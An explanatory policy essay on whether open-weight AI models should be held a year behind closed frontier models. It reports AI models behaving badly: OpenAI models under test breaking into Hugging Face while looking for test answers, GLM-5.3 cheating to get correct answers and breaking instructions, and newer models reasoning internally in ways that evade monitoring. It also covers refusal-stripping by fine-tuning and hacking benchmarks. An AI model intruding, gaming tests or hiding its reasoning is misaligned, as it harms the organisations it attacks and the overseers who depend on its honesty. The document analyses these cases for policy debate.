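# The case against keeping open AI models behind the closed frontier

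## What a deliberate lag is and who rejects it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change it. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but strictly, open-source AI also comes with the code and the information about training data that an outsider would need to study and rebuild the model. Most of the models in this dispute do not include these.

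The distinction matters for misuse because the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and monitor use so that staff can suspend accounts. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters or monitoring, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means giving the finished model some further training. A hospital can use the same technique to adapt a model to its own records, so a developer cannot easily allow one use without the other.

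The frontier is the capability level of the best models available at a given time. Closed models have mostly set it, and the best open-weight models have followed after a delay, called the observed lag. This lag can arise without anyone wanting it, because open developers have less money or fewer chips. They can shorten it, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A deliberate lag is a gap that someone keeps on purpose, by company policy or by law, between the closed release of a capability and its open release. When an open developer catches up, an observed lag disappears, but a deliberate lag requires the developer to hold back its finished model.

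### The one-year proposal

In August 2024 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, discussed open models in *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, an episode of the company's podcast. He called openness almost always a good thing and pointed to Google's own record, which includes publishing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He made an exception for technology that can be used as readily for harm as for good, including advanced AI. Open release seemed fine to him at the time, but he expected it to become dangerous within two to four years, as systems began to act more on their own. He suggested that perhaps labs should open only models that are about a year behind the frontier. He thought DeepMind would probably work that way, and was more or less doing so already with Gemma, its family of small open-weight models.

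Hassabis's reason was that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. If a bad actor misuses a closed model, the developer can cut off access, but copies of released weights sit on machines the developer does not control. He compared the decision to release them to walking through a one-way door.

That explains caution in general, but not why waiting a year would help. The best explanation comes from an opponent of the lag. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks grants that the risks of models behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood", while a model at the frontier may have a risk profile nobody has seen before. On this view, the closed model serves as a trial run. Its developer watches how people use it for a year, and can cut off access, before anyone releases the weights of an equivalent model.

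The suggestion would need more detail to work as a rule for labs. "A year behind" could mean behind the best closed model from any lab or behind the lab's own best, and these can differ a good deal. It is also unclear what should happen if the trial run has gone badly by the end of the year. Hassabis also has a commercial stake, since Google sells access to its closed Gemini models.

### What OpenAI and Meta have done

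On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, came close to the closed o4-mini on core reasoning tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). OpenAI had released o4-mini in April, so gpt-oss-120b trailed it by less than four months. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 and kept it closed.

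OpenAI shared Hassabis's worry. In a passage of the gpt-oss model card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the company warned that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke access. So before release, its researchers tested what an attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level the company labels "High" capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance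 the open frontier.

That last comparison measures marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release. Brooks treats gpt-oss as a case of a company opening a model partly because the model trailed the closed frontier, and the comparison with o3 supports him. But OpenAI asked whether the model was dangerous and whether it added much to existing dangers, rather than applying a rule about time.

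Meta has been less consistent. It had championed open models at the frontier, but on 30 July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By the end of August, as Brooks noted, Meta had also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model. In 2026 it declined to release the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, and cited safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*.

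Zuckerberg partly returned to open release on 10 August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he called restricting the open-source ecosystem a mistake and promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that Meta opened Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, the same day. On 12 October Meta launched what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its "most capable models" and offered them through its own services. Three days later it released the weights of a less capable model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

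By autumn 2026 Meta was keeping its best models closed and opening the next step down. This was roughly the arrangement Hassabis had floated, though less than a year passed between the closed release of Muse Spark and the open one. Meta has not called this a policy. It said it was opening Muse Spark because it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, and it reported that the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. Money may explain part of the pattern, since a company that sells access to its best model has a reason to keep the weights private whatever it thinks about safety.

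### Bans, thresholds and tests

Three other kinds of rule can look like a deliberate lag. The table shows how each would treat a harmless model at the frontier and a dangerous one two years behind it.

| Rule | What decides the release of weights | Harmless model at the frontier | Dangerous model two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lag | Distance from the best closed models | Must wait | May go out |
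| Capability threshold | What the model itself can do | May go out | Stays closed |
| Pre-release testing | Completion of a test, or a pass where the law demands one | May go out after the test | May go out, unless the law demands a pass |
| Ban on open weights | Openness itself | Stays closed | Stays closed |

A lag is therefore stricter than a threshold for some models and more lenient for others, so an argument against one may not work against the other. For example, if frontier models turn out to be harmless, that is a reason not to make their developers wait, but it is no objection to a threshold, because harmless models would pass it.

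In practice the categories overlap. Brooks describes bills in the US Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release, which combines a threshold with a licence. He also cites AI researchers who call for "precautionary friction", an enforced gap between closed and open releases, which is a deliberate lag in the full sense. Several American states have considered making developers liable for what others do with their models, often with exemptions for models that were cheap to train. Such a law can produce a lag even if no legislator intends one. If liability starts at a certain size, and a developer cannot supervise the people who download its weights, its safest course is to release only models below that size.

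Hassabis's July 2026 plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is harder to classify. It proposes an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that met certain scores on them would count as "Frontier-class". Labs would share such models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The framework could apply to open and closed models from any country, and weaker models would be exempt.

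This is pre-release testing, and a wait that applies equally to open and closed models does not widen the gap between them. The exemption could widen it, because the body would keep updating its benchmarks as models improved. The threshold below which developers may release without review would then rise with the frontier but stay below it, and open developers who wanted to avoid review would always have a reason to stay under it. Requiring models to pass the tests could also be harder on open models if the assessors considered what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned away its refusals. Hassabis also wants labs to help fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, but the developer of an open model can do this only for people who choose to download the new version.

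Still, a developer could release a frontier open-weight model as soon as it passed the review, which a one-year lag would not allow. How much the plan would work like a lag depends on where the standards body set the pass mark. Zuckerberg objects even to the 30-day review period, for any model. In his August essay he argued that slowing American releases by a month could put the country's lead at risk, and he offered the government early access to half-trained models instead of a fixed review period.

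### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is the text that much of the opposing camp shares. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published it in October 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, and it has 1,821 signatures. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but say the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

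They then ask for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims. The first is to understand AI's risks and harms faster through independent research and shared knowledge. The second is to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems. The third is to lower barriers for new companies that want to build responsible AI.

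The statement does not address a lag, and its signatories admit to "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", which is the question a lag raises. Someone who favoured Hassabis's one-year gap could have signed without contradiction, since the gap ends in open release and the statement rejects only the claim that proprietary control is the *sole* route to safety. Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author, both signatories, described their purpose in similarly moderate terms a week later in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They wrote that openness cannot solve every problem with AI, but that it is not a threat either. They wanted well-designed regulation and new approaches to responsible release, and they objected to proposals that would shut open-source AI down.

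The signers included Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models; and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Academic critics of the large AI companies, such as Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, signed alongside them.

### LeCun, Delangue, Andreessen and Brooks

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023. He argued that open sharing lets many people find and fix faults, and that access to state-of-the-art AI will increasingly determine who gets economic opportunities (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). Meta stood to gain from the outcome he recommended, an open model that becomes the industry's common standard.

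Clem Delangue is co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face. OpenAI and Meta both distributed the weights described above through its site, so a rule that kept the strongest models off it would directly hurt the company's business. Hugging Face also signed Nvidia's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, but reject prohibition as the answer.

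Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, which invests in young technology companies, including ones that build open models or build on them. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called for open source to face no regulatory barriers. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* makes a mostly economic case that open models weaken market concentration and lower prices. Andreessen and others in the camp often also accuse the leading AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that these companies seek rules that would protect them from competitors.

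These people mostly argue against restricting open models in general, so their objections to a lag usually have to be inferred, imperfectly, from that wider position. LeCun's remark about state-of-the-art access counts against a lag, because a year-old model is no longer state of the art. But in the same testimony he told the senators that not every model "can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed the White House's voluntary safety commitments and common standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. A developer could keep its newest model closed for a year without contradicting any of these concessions.

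Brooks's essay of August 2025 is the fullest attack on the lag itself. Brooks saw OpenAI's and Meta's decisions as evidence of an "unspoken consensus" among American companies to release open models only behind the frontier. He argued that this was a mistake even if the companies' worries were sincere. He grants that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones, other things being equal, that users can strip out refusals "sometimes with trivial ease", and that a bad release may be impossible to withdraw. But he objects that if the gap is permanent and frontier models become necessary for useful work, businesses, researchers and public agencies will have to rent them from a few firms, and will be unable to inspect them, adapt them or run them privately. Older open models would not solve this problem for work that needs current ones.

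Brooks is nonetheless much less absolute than Andreessen. He would restrict technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, as well as powerful open models when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If necessary, he would also require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document why they went ahead. Much of this overlaps with Hassabis's plan of the following year, but Hassabis would eventually keep frontier models that failed testing off the American market, while Brooks's evaluation requirement would leave the release decision with the developer.

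## The argument that open models make AI safer

Supporters of a lag assume that releasing powerful weights costs some safety and that waiting lowers the cost. Many of their opponents reject the assumption. They think open release makes AI safer on balance, so a lag would do harm even if it cost developers nothing. Nobody in the camp sets the case out in full, but it can be put together from five claims:

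1. Outsiders find flaws in a model that its developer misses. LeCun told the Senate this, and the Mozilla signatories agree.
2. Independent safety research needs weights. The Mozilla signatories want openness partly for the sake of such research.
3. Attackers will have strong AI whatever the rules on open release. Delangue relies on this.
4. Defenders therefore need tools as strong as the attackers'. This is also Delangue's view.
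5. A deliberate lag withholds those tools. Brooks's objection to renting frontier models comes closest to this.

The claim that open models make AI safer combines two arguments, one that people must be able to examine strong models and the other that they must be able to use them. Either could be sound without the other, and they differ in how current an open model must be. An old model may be well worth examining, but a defender may have little use for a model far behind the attacker's.

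### Reading code and testing weights

The claim about outsiders comes from open-source software. Anyone can read the code, and defenders of open source argue that many readers catch more bugs than one company's staff. A programmer who suspects a fault can find the line that causes it, see why it is wrong and propose a replacement, which other programmers then check. Leading figures in open-source software signed the Mozilla statement, including Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative.

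Nobody can read weights in this way. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, told a Senate forum that anyone who looks inside an AI system sees only "trillions of fractional numbers". No one can point to the number that makes a model help with a cyberattack. Stanford computer scientist James Landay makes a similar point in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), although Landay wants more openness. Someone who downloads a model's weights still cannot see "why it behaves the way it does", so Landay calls such a release "open distribution" rather than an open model.

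Outsiders can test open models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor cheated to get correct answers and broke instructions when the security company Irregular tested it.

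Outsiders found these real flaws, but they may not have needed the weights to do so. Testers can also observe refusing and cheating through an interface, which is how CAISI examined American closed models. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of those models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. The advantage of open weights was that CAISI needed nothing from Z.ai. That would matter more to a university group or a small company, which is unlikely to get special versions of a closed model.

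The comparison with software also fails after someone finds a flaw. When a software maintainer publishes a patch, most users have a reason to install it because the flaw endangers them. Some flaws in models also endanger the user. If a malicious email can hijack an AI agent, the agent's owner will want the corrected version. But if the flaw is that the model will help its user attack somebody else, a user who wants that help will keep the old copy, which the developer cannot change or delete.

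So for the flaws that matter most to supporters of a lag, outside scrutiny does the most good before the weights are public. Z.ai seems to have accepted this in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is much shorter than a year, but one of the leading open developers chose to delay.

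### Andreessen and the black box

Much of this difficulty would disappear if researchers could read a network's workings as programmers read code. Andreessen told the Senate in October 2023 more or less that they could, saying that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of not being able to see how a model arrives at its outputs.

The people who build the models have not agreed that the problem of understanding them was solved in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, maker of the closed Claude models, has written since then that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His company has a team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. For years the team's main aim was to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes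 how the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains. If the problem had been solved in 2023, these two leading laboratories would probably not have spent years on it and then scaled back their aims.

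Lindsey also gives a reason to think models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers have been able to monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, but as models improve, more of that reasoning takes place internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The best evidence on Andreessen's side appeared three years after he spoke. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the field had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces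 and the fronts of cars. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the whole model will do when a stranger gives it a new task. The hypothesis does not justify the 2023 claim either, since Cammarata himself held the pessimistic view until recently.

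The case against a lag does not need Andreessen's claim and is probably stronger without it. If models were already no longer black boxes, outsiders would have less research left to do, which would weaken one of the main reasons for giving them weights.

### Which research needs frontier weights

The research argument for open models holds even though the comparison with code fails. If nobody understands these systems, that is a reason to let more people study them, and some of that work can't be done from outside. A closed model's interface returns text, but interpretability researchers usually need the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and often need to measure how changing one layer affects the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is quite critical of open release, but its mid-2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges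 that some safety research requires access to weights, including work by AISI's own Model Transparency team.

A good example is the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* in October. It reads the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation, before it has produced an answer. It builds on an earlier method that uses Jacobians, matrices that record how strongly the numbers at one point in a network influence those further on. The earlier method averages these matrices over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the model's internal states into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier method.

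All of this requires access to the inside of a model. But the public demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many. A lag aimed at the frontier would probably not have kept researchers from using the smaller model.

Cammarata's work is more demanding because the essay's conclusions extend to models with trillions of parameters. Goodfire has no frontier model of its own, so it presumably used very large open ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's findings but regretted that outsiders have "no idea" whether the techniques apply to closed models whose architecture is secret.

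Lindsey's update supports a better argument for open weights at the frontier. If the newest models hide more of their reasoning than older ones, a researcher with year-old weights can still build tools, but may never see the behaviour the tools are meant to catch. AISI found that the leading open models trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that is typical, a strict one-year lag would make the best weights available to outsiders five to eight months older than they are now. That would matter more to someone looking for new kinds of misbehaviour than to someone developing general methods, who would lose little.

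Laboratories could make up part of the loss by letting outside researchers work on closed models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, surveys existing arrangements and ways to improve them. Such access could include the newest systems, which currently do not have open weights. But the developer usually chooses the researchers and can end the arrangement.

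### The Hugging Face incident

The most famous example for the argument about defenders is an intrusion that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reports in *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) that its own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done.

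They first gave the logs to closed models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work". The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. No attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

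"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He argued that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so "defenders need the same capabilities", and that open source is the fastest way to get them to everyone, not just the biggest companies. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the episode a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier.

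Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because an open model did the job when the closed ones would not. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed to do the job. The incident also supports the claim that attackers will have strong AI anyway, though in an unexpected way. The intruders came from a closed laboratory, so no rule about open weights would have stopped them.

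But GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models. CAISI put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, although Forlini relayed a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, 57.2. The intruders included GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, and a still more capable internal prototype. The defenders therefore managed with a weaker model than the attackers had, which is the opposite of what Delangue's conclusion requires.

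This is limited evidence. Reading logs is a different task from building exploits, and probably an easier one. OpenAI's models were also looking for the answers to a test, not trying to cause damage, and a malicious attacker of the same skill might have left less time for analysis.

The incident does count against a lag as long as the one Hassabis suggested. If open models had to stay a year behind, GLM-5.2 could not have been released before December 2026 if the lag were measured by overall ability, or February 2027 if it were measured by hacking ability. In July 2026 Hugging Face would have had to use an open model about as good as the closed models of mid-2025. That might have been enough to analyse the logs, but the company's disclosure does not mention trying a weaker model. A four-month lag in hacking ability would not have delayed GLM-5.2's release.

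The closed models were capable of helping Hugging Face but refused, so another possible remedy is to identify legitimate defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own machines before an incident.

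Vetted access would not provide everything the open model did here. A defender would normally still have to send attack data, and perhaps stolen credentials, to another company. Small teams may also struggle to pass the vetting. Z.ai made this complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should go to smaller security teams and open-source developers as well as a limited set of closed-model users, Baptista and Chen reported. But open weights are not enough for a small team either, because somebody has to pay for the computers. Delangue's requests to OpenAI after the break-in included $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

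### Whether equal tools favour the defender

Even if attackers and defenders got the same models at the same time, Delangue's argument would still need defenders to gain at least as much from them, and Amodei doubts that they would. In a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, partly in answer to the industry letter on open weights, he wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with pandemic potential, using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can write a patch in a day and send it out over the internet, but people have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine, however quickly an AI system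 designs it.

Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, but the objection does not depend on it. Equal access to information does not give two sides equal power when one side's task is much slower than the other's. The objection also undermines the Mozilla signatories' general claim about scrutiny, because scrutiny helps only if someone can act in time on what it reveals.

The best reply for opponents of a lag is that the danger Amodei describes calls for a capability threshold instead. If defence against an engineered virus takes several years, an open model that can help make one will be nearly as dangerous if released twelve months after its closed equivalent as if released on the same day. Amodei's own proposal also fits a threshold better than a lag. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", opposed a ban, and asked for mandatory safety tests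 of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Brooks, who would restrict an open model on strong evidence of unacceptable risk, could accept much of this.

The reply is weaker in cybersecurity, where a few months can make a difference. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed ones. Anthropic tried to use the gap this way by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached the public. Such a lag gives the defenders chosen by the developer better tools than most attackers have. How much safer it makes everyone depends on how many of the flaws are then fixed.

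Criminals can also benefit from the privacy that Hugging Face valued in GLM-5.2, which it could run with no provider watching or refusing. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects private models at this level to let criminals manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Advocates can respond that by early October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports this observation by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. The lack of known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face could not until OpenAI came forward.

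## The argument that the risks do not justify waiting

An opponent of a lag can argue that the dangers of open release are too small, or too poorly established, to justify waiting, without claiming that openness makes AI safer. LeCun argues that the dangers are small. Brooks argues that nobody should restrict open models without good evidence that the dangers are large. If some open models later turned out to be dangerous, that could prove LeCun wrong, but Brooks could still be right about how to regulate.

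### LeCun and the printing press

LeCun spoke at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, some months after he left Meta. According to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he argued against people who want to regulate access to AI because criminals might use it for cyberattacks or bioweapon recipes. He called these dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limiting access on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He made the same comparison in June at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. In remarks reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted printing, yet it brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He added that security did not worry him much, since people had fixed the spam and scams that came with email.

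LeCun was opposing bans in both speeches, not a lag. At the UN, he was attacking a ban on open-source AI. At VivaTech, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he was reacting to an American decision to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models, and he added: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The analogy suits bans better than delays. If a king had made printers wait a year before printing each new book, knowledge would have spread more slowly, but everyone would eventually have got the books. The analogy also fits AI agents poorly, because an agent can carry out much of a break-in itself instead of only explaining how locks work, as a book does.

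LeCun's confidence comes partly from a low opinion of language models. He thinks they are good at storing and repeating what people already know but are "not very smart", as he put it in the speech that Belshaw transcribed. He does not expect human-level AI in the next two or three years, and he does not think language models will lead to it. His new company, AMI Labs, is building a world model, a different kind of system meant to predict the consequences of actions. He therefore has a commercial stake in this view, though he held it long before he founded the company.

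Even if LeCun is right, most misuse does not require human-level intelligence. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Hacking is largely coding, and a computer can also check whether an exploit works. His exception therefore covers the field where the evidence of danger is strongest. His scepticism is more persuasive about biology, where an attacker would also need laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text.

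### Brooks and the burden of proof

People usually estimate a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. In his AI Frontiers essay, Brooks adds a third factor, confidence in those two estimates, and asks that the evidence for any restriction meet "a minimum threshold of confidence". Until it does, he argues, developers should be free to release powerful open models. Even when the evidence meets that threshold, regulators should weigh the risk against the benefits and look for cheaper protections elsewhere. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can control what they sell, and security companies can fix the flaws that hackers exploit. Brooks also argues that nobody would accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm.

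When he wrote this in August 2025, he could cite that year's International AI Safety Report, which found AI's ultimate effect on the balance between attackers and defenders "unclear". He judged that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That judgment was defensible then, but it is much harder to defend for hacking now.

Brooks does not say how much confidence is enough, or who should decide. When evidence is scarce, the default decides whether a model is released, and evidence about a new capability is scarcest just before release. A regulator can also lift a mistaken delay a month later, but nobody can take back weights that a regulator wrongly allowed out. Brooks could reply that waiting also does lasting damage if businesses come to depend on a few closed providers in the meantime.

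a16z has a simpler rule, which is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. This would exclude a lag altogether, since a lag restrains developers who have harmed nobody. The rule works well for ordinary crimes such as fraud, which are illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. It works less well if the police cannot find the attacker, and a hacker who runs an open model privately leaves no records with a provider. Nor is punishment much of a remedy for a catastrophe. a16z seems to recognise that some risks need separate treatment, because its roadmap for federal legislation has a pillar on catastrophic cyber and national security risks, which it discusses in a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*.

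### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

To apply Brooks's standard, a regulator must decide which harms to attribute to an open release. The usual answer is to count only its marginal risk. Suppose criminals attempting 100 break-ins would succeed in 20 with existing tools and in 23 with a new open model. The marginal risk is three break-ins, because the other 20 would have happened anyway.

Now suppose a second developer releases a slightly better model. Its baseline is 23, so if criminals using the new model succeed 26 times, the marginal risk is again three. After five such releases, they succeed 35 times. Each developer can truthfully report adding only three break-ins, although the total has risen by three-quarters.

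OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because even its most dangerous version added little to what other open models could do. The main weakness of this reasoning is that the other models keep improving. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the comparison is "based on a moving target". They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for later releases.

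The comparison is still correct for a single developer. Withholding the fifth model would prevent three break-ins, not fifteen, because the first four models would still be in circulation. But a lag would apply to every release in the series, so its supporters can fairly count all fifteen. The number it would prevent depends on how many developers obeyed it. If three of the five worked in countries that ignored the rule, most of the increase would happen anyway.

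The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

Opponents of restrictions can no longer rely on that conclusion, because it was a judgement about the models of 2024. President Trump also rescinded the executive order under which the NTIA wrote its report, in January 2025. By August 2026 his administration had a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excluded open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). CAISI does some of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted by testing the leading Chinese open models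 and publishing the results.

### The evidence on biology and hacking

The best evidence for LeCun's side is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is stronger evidence than a written test of a model's knowledge, because it measures what people manage to do with the model's advice. But the models dated from mid-2025, and a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. It also did not test trained biologists or the more capable models that worry Amodei.

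Researchers have tested models' hacking ability more often and more recently. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32 per cent on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

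The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so success there does not mean the model could break into a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

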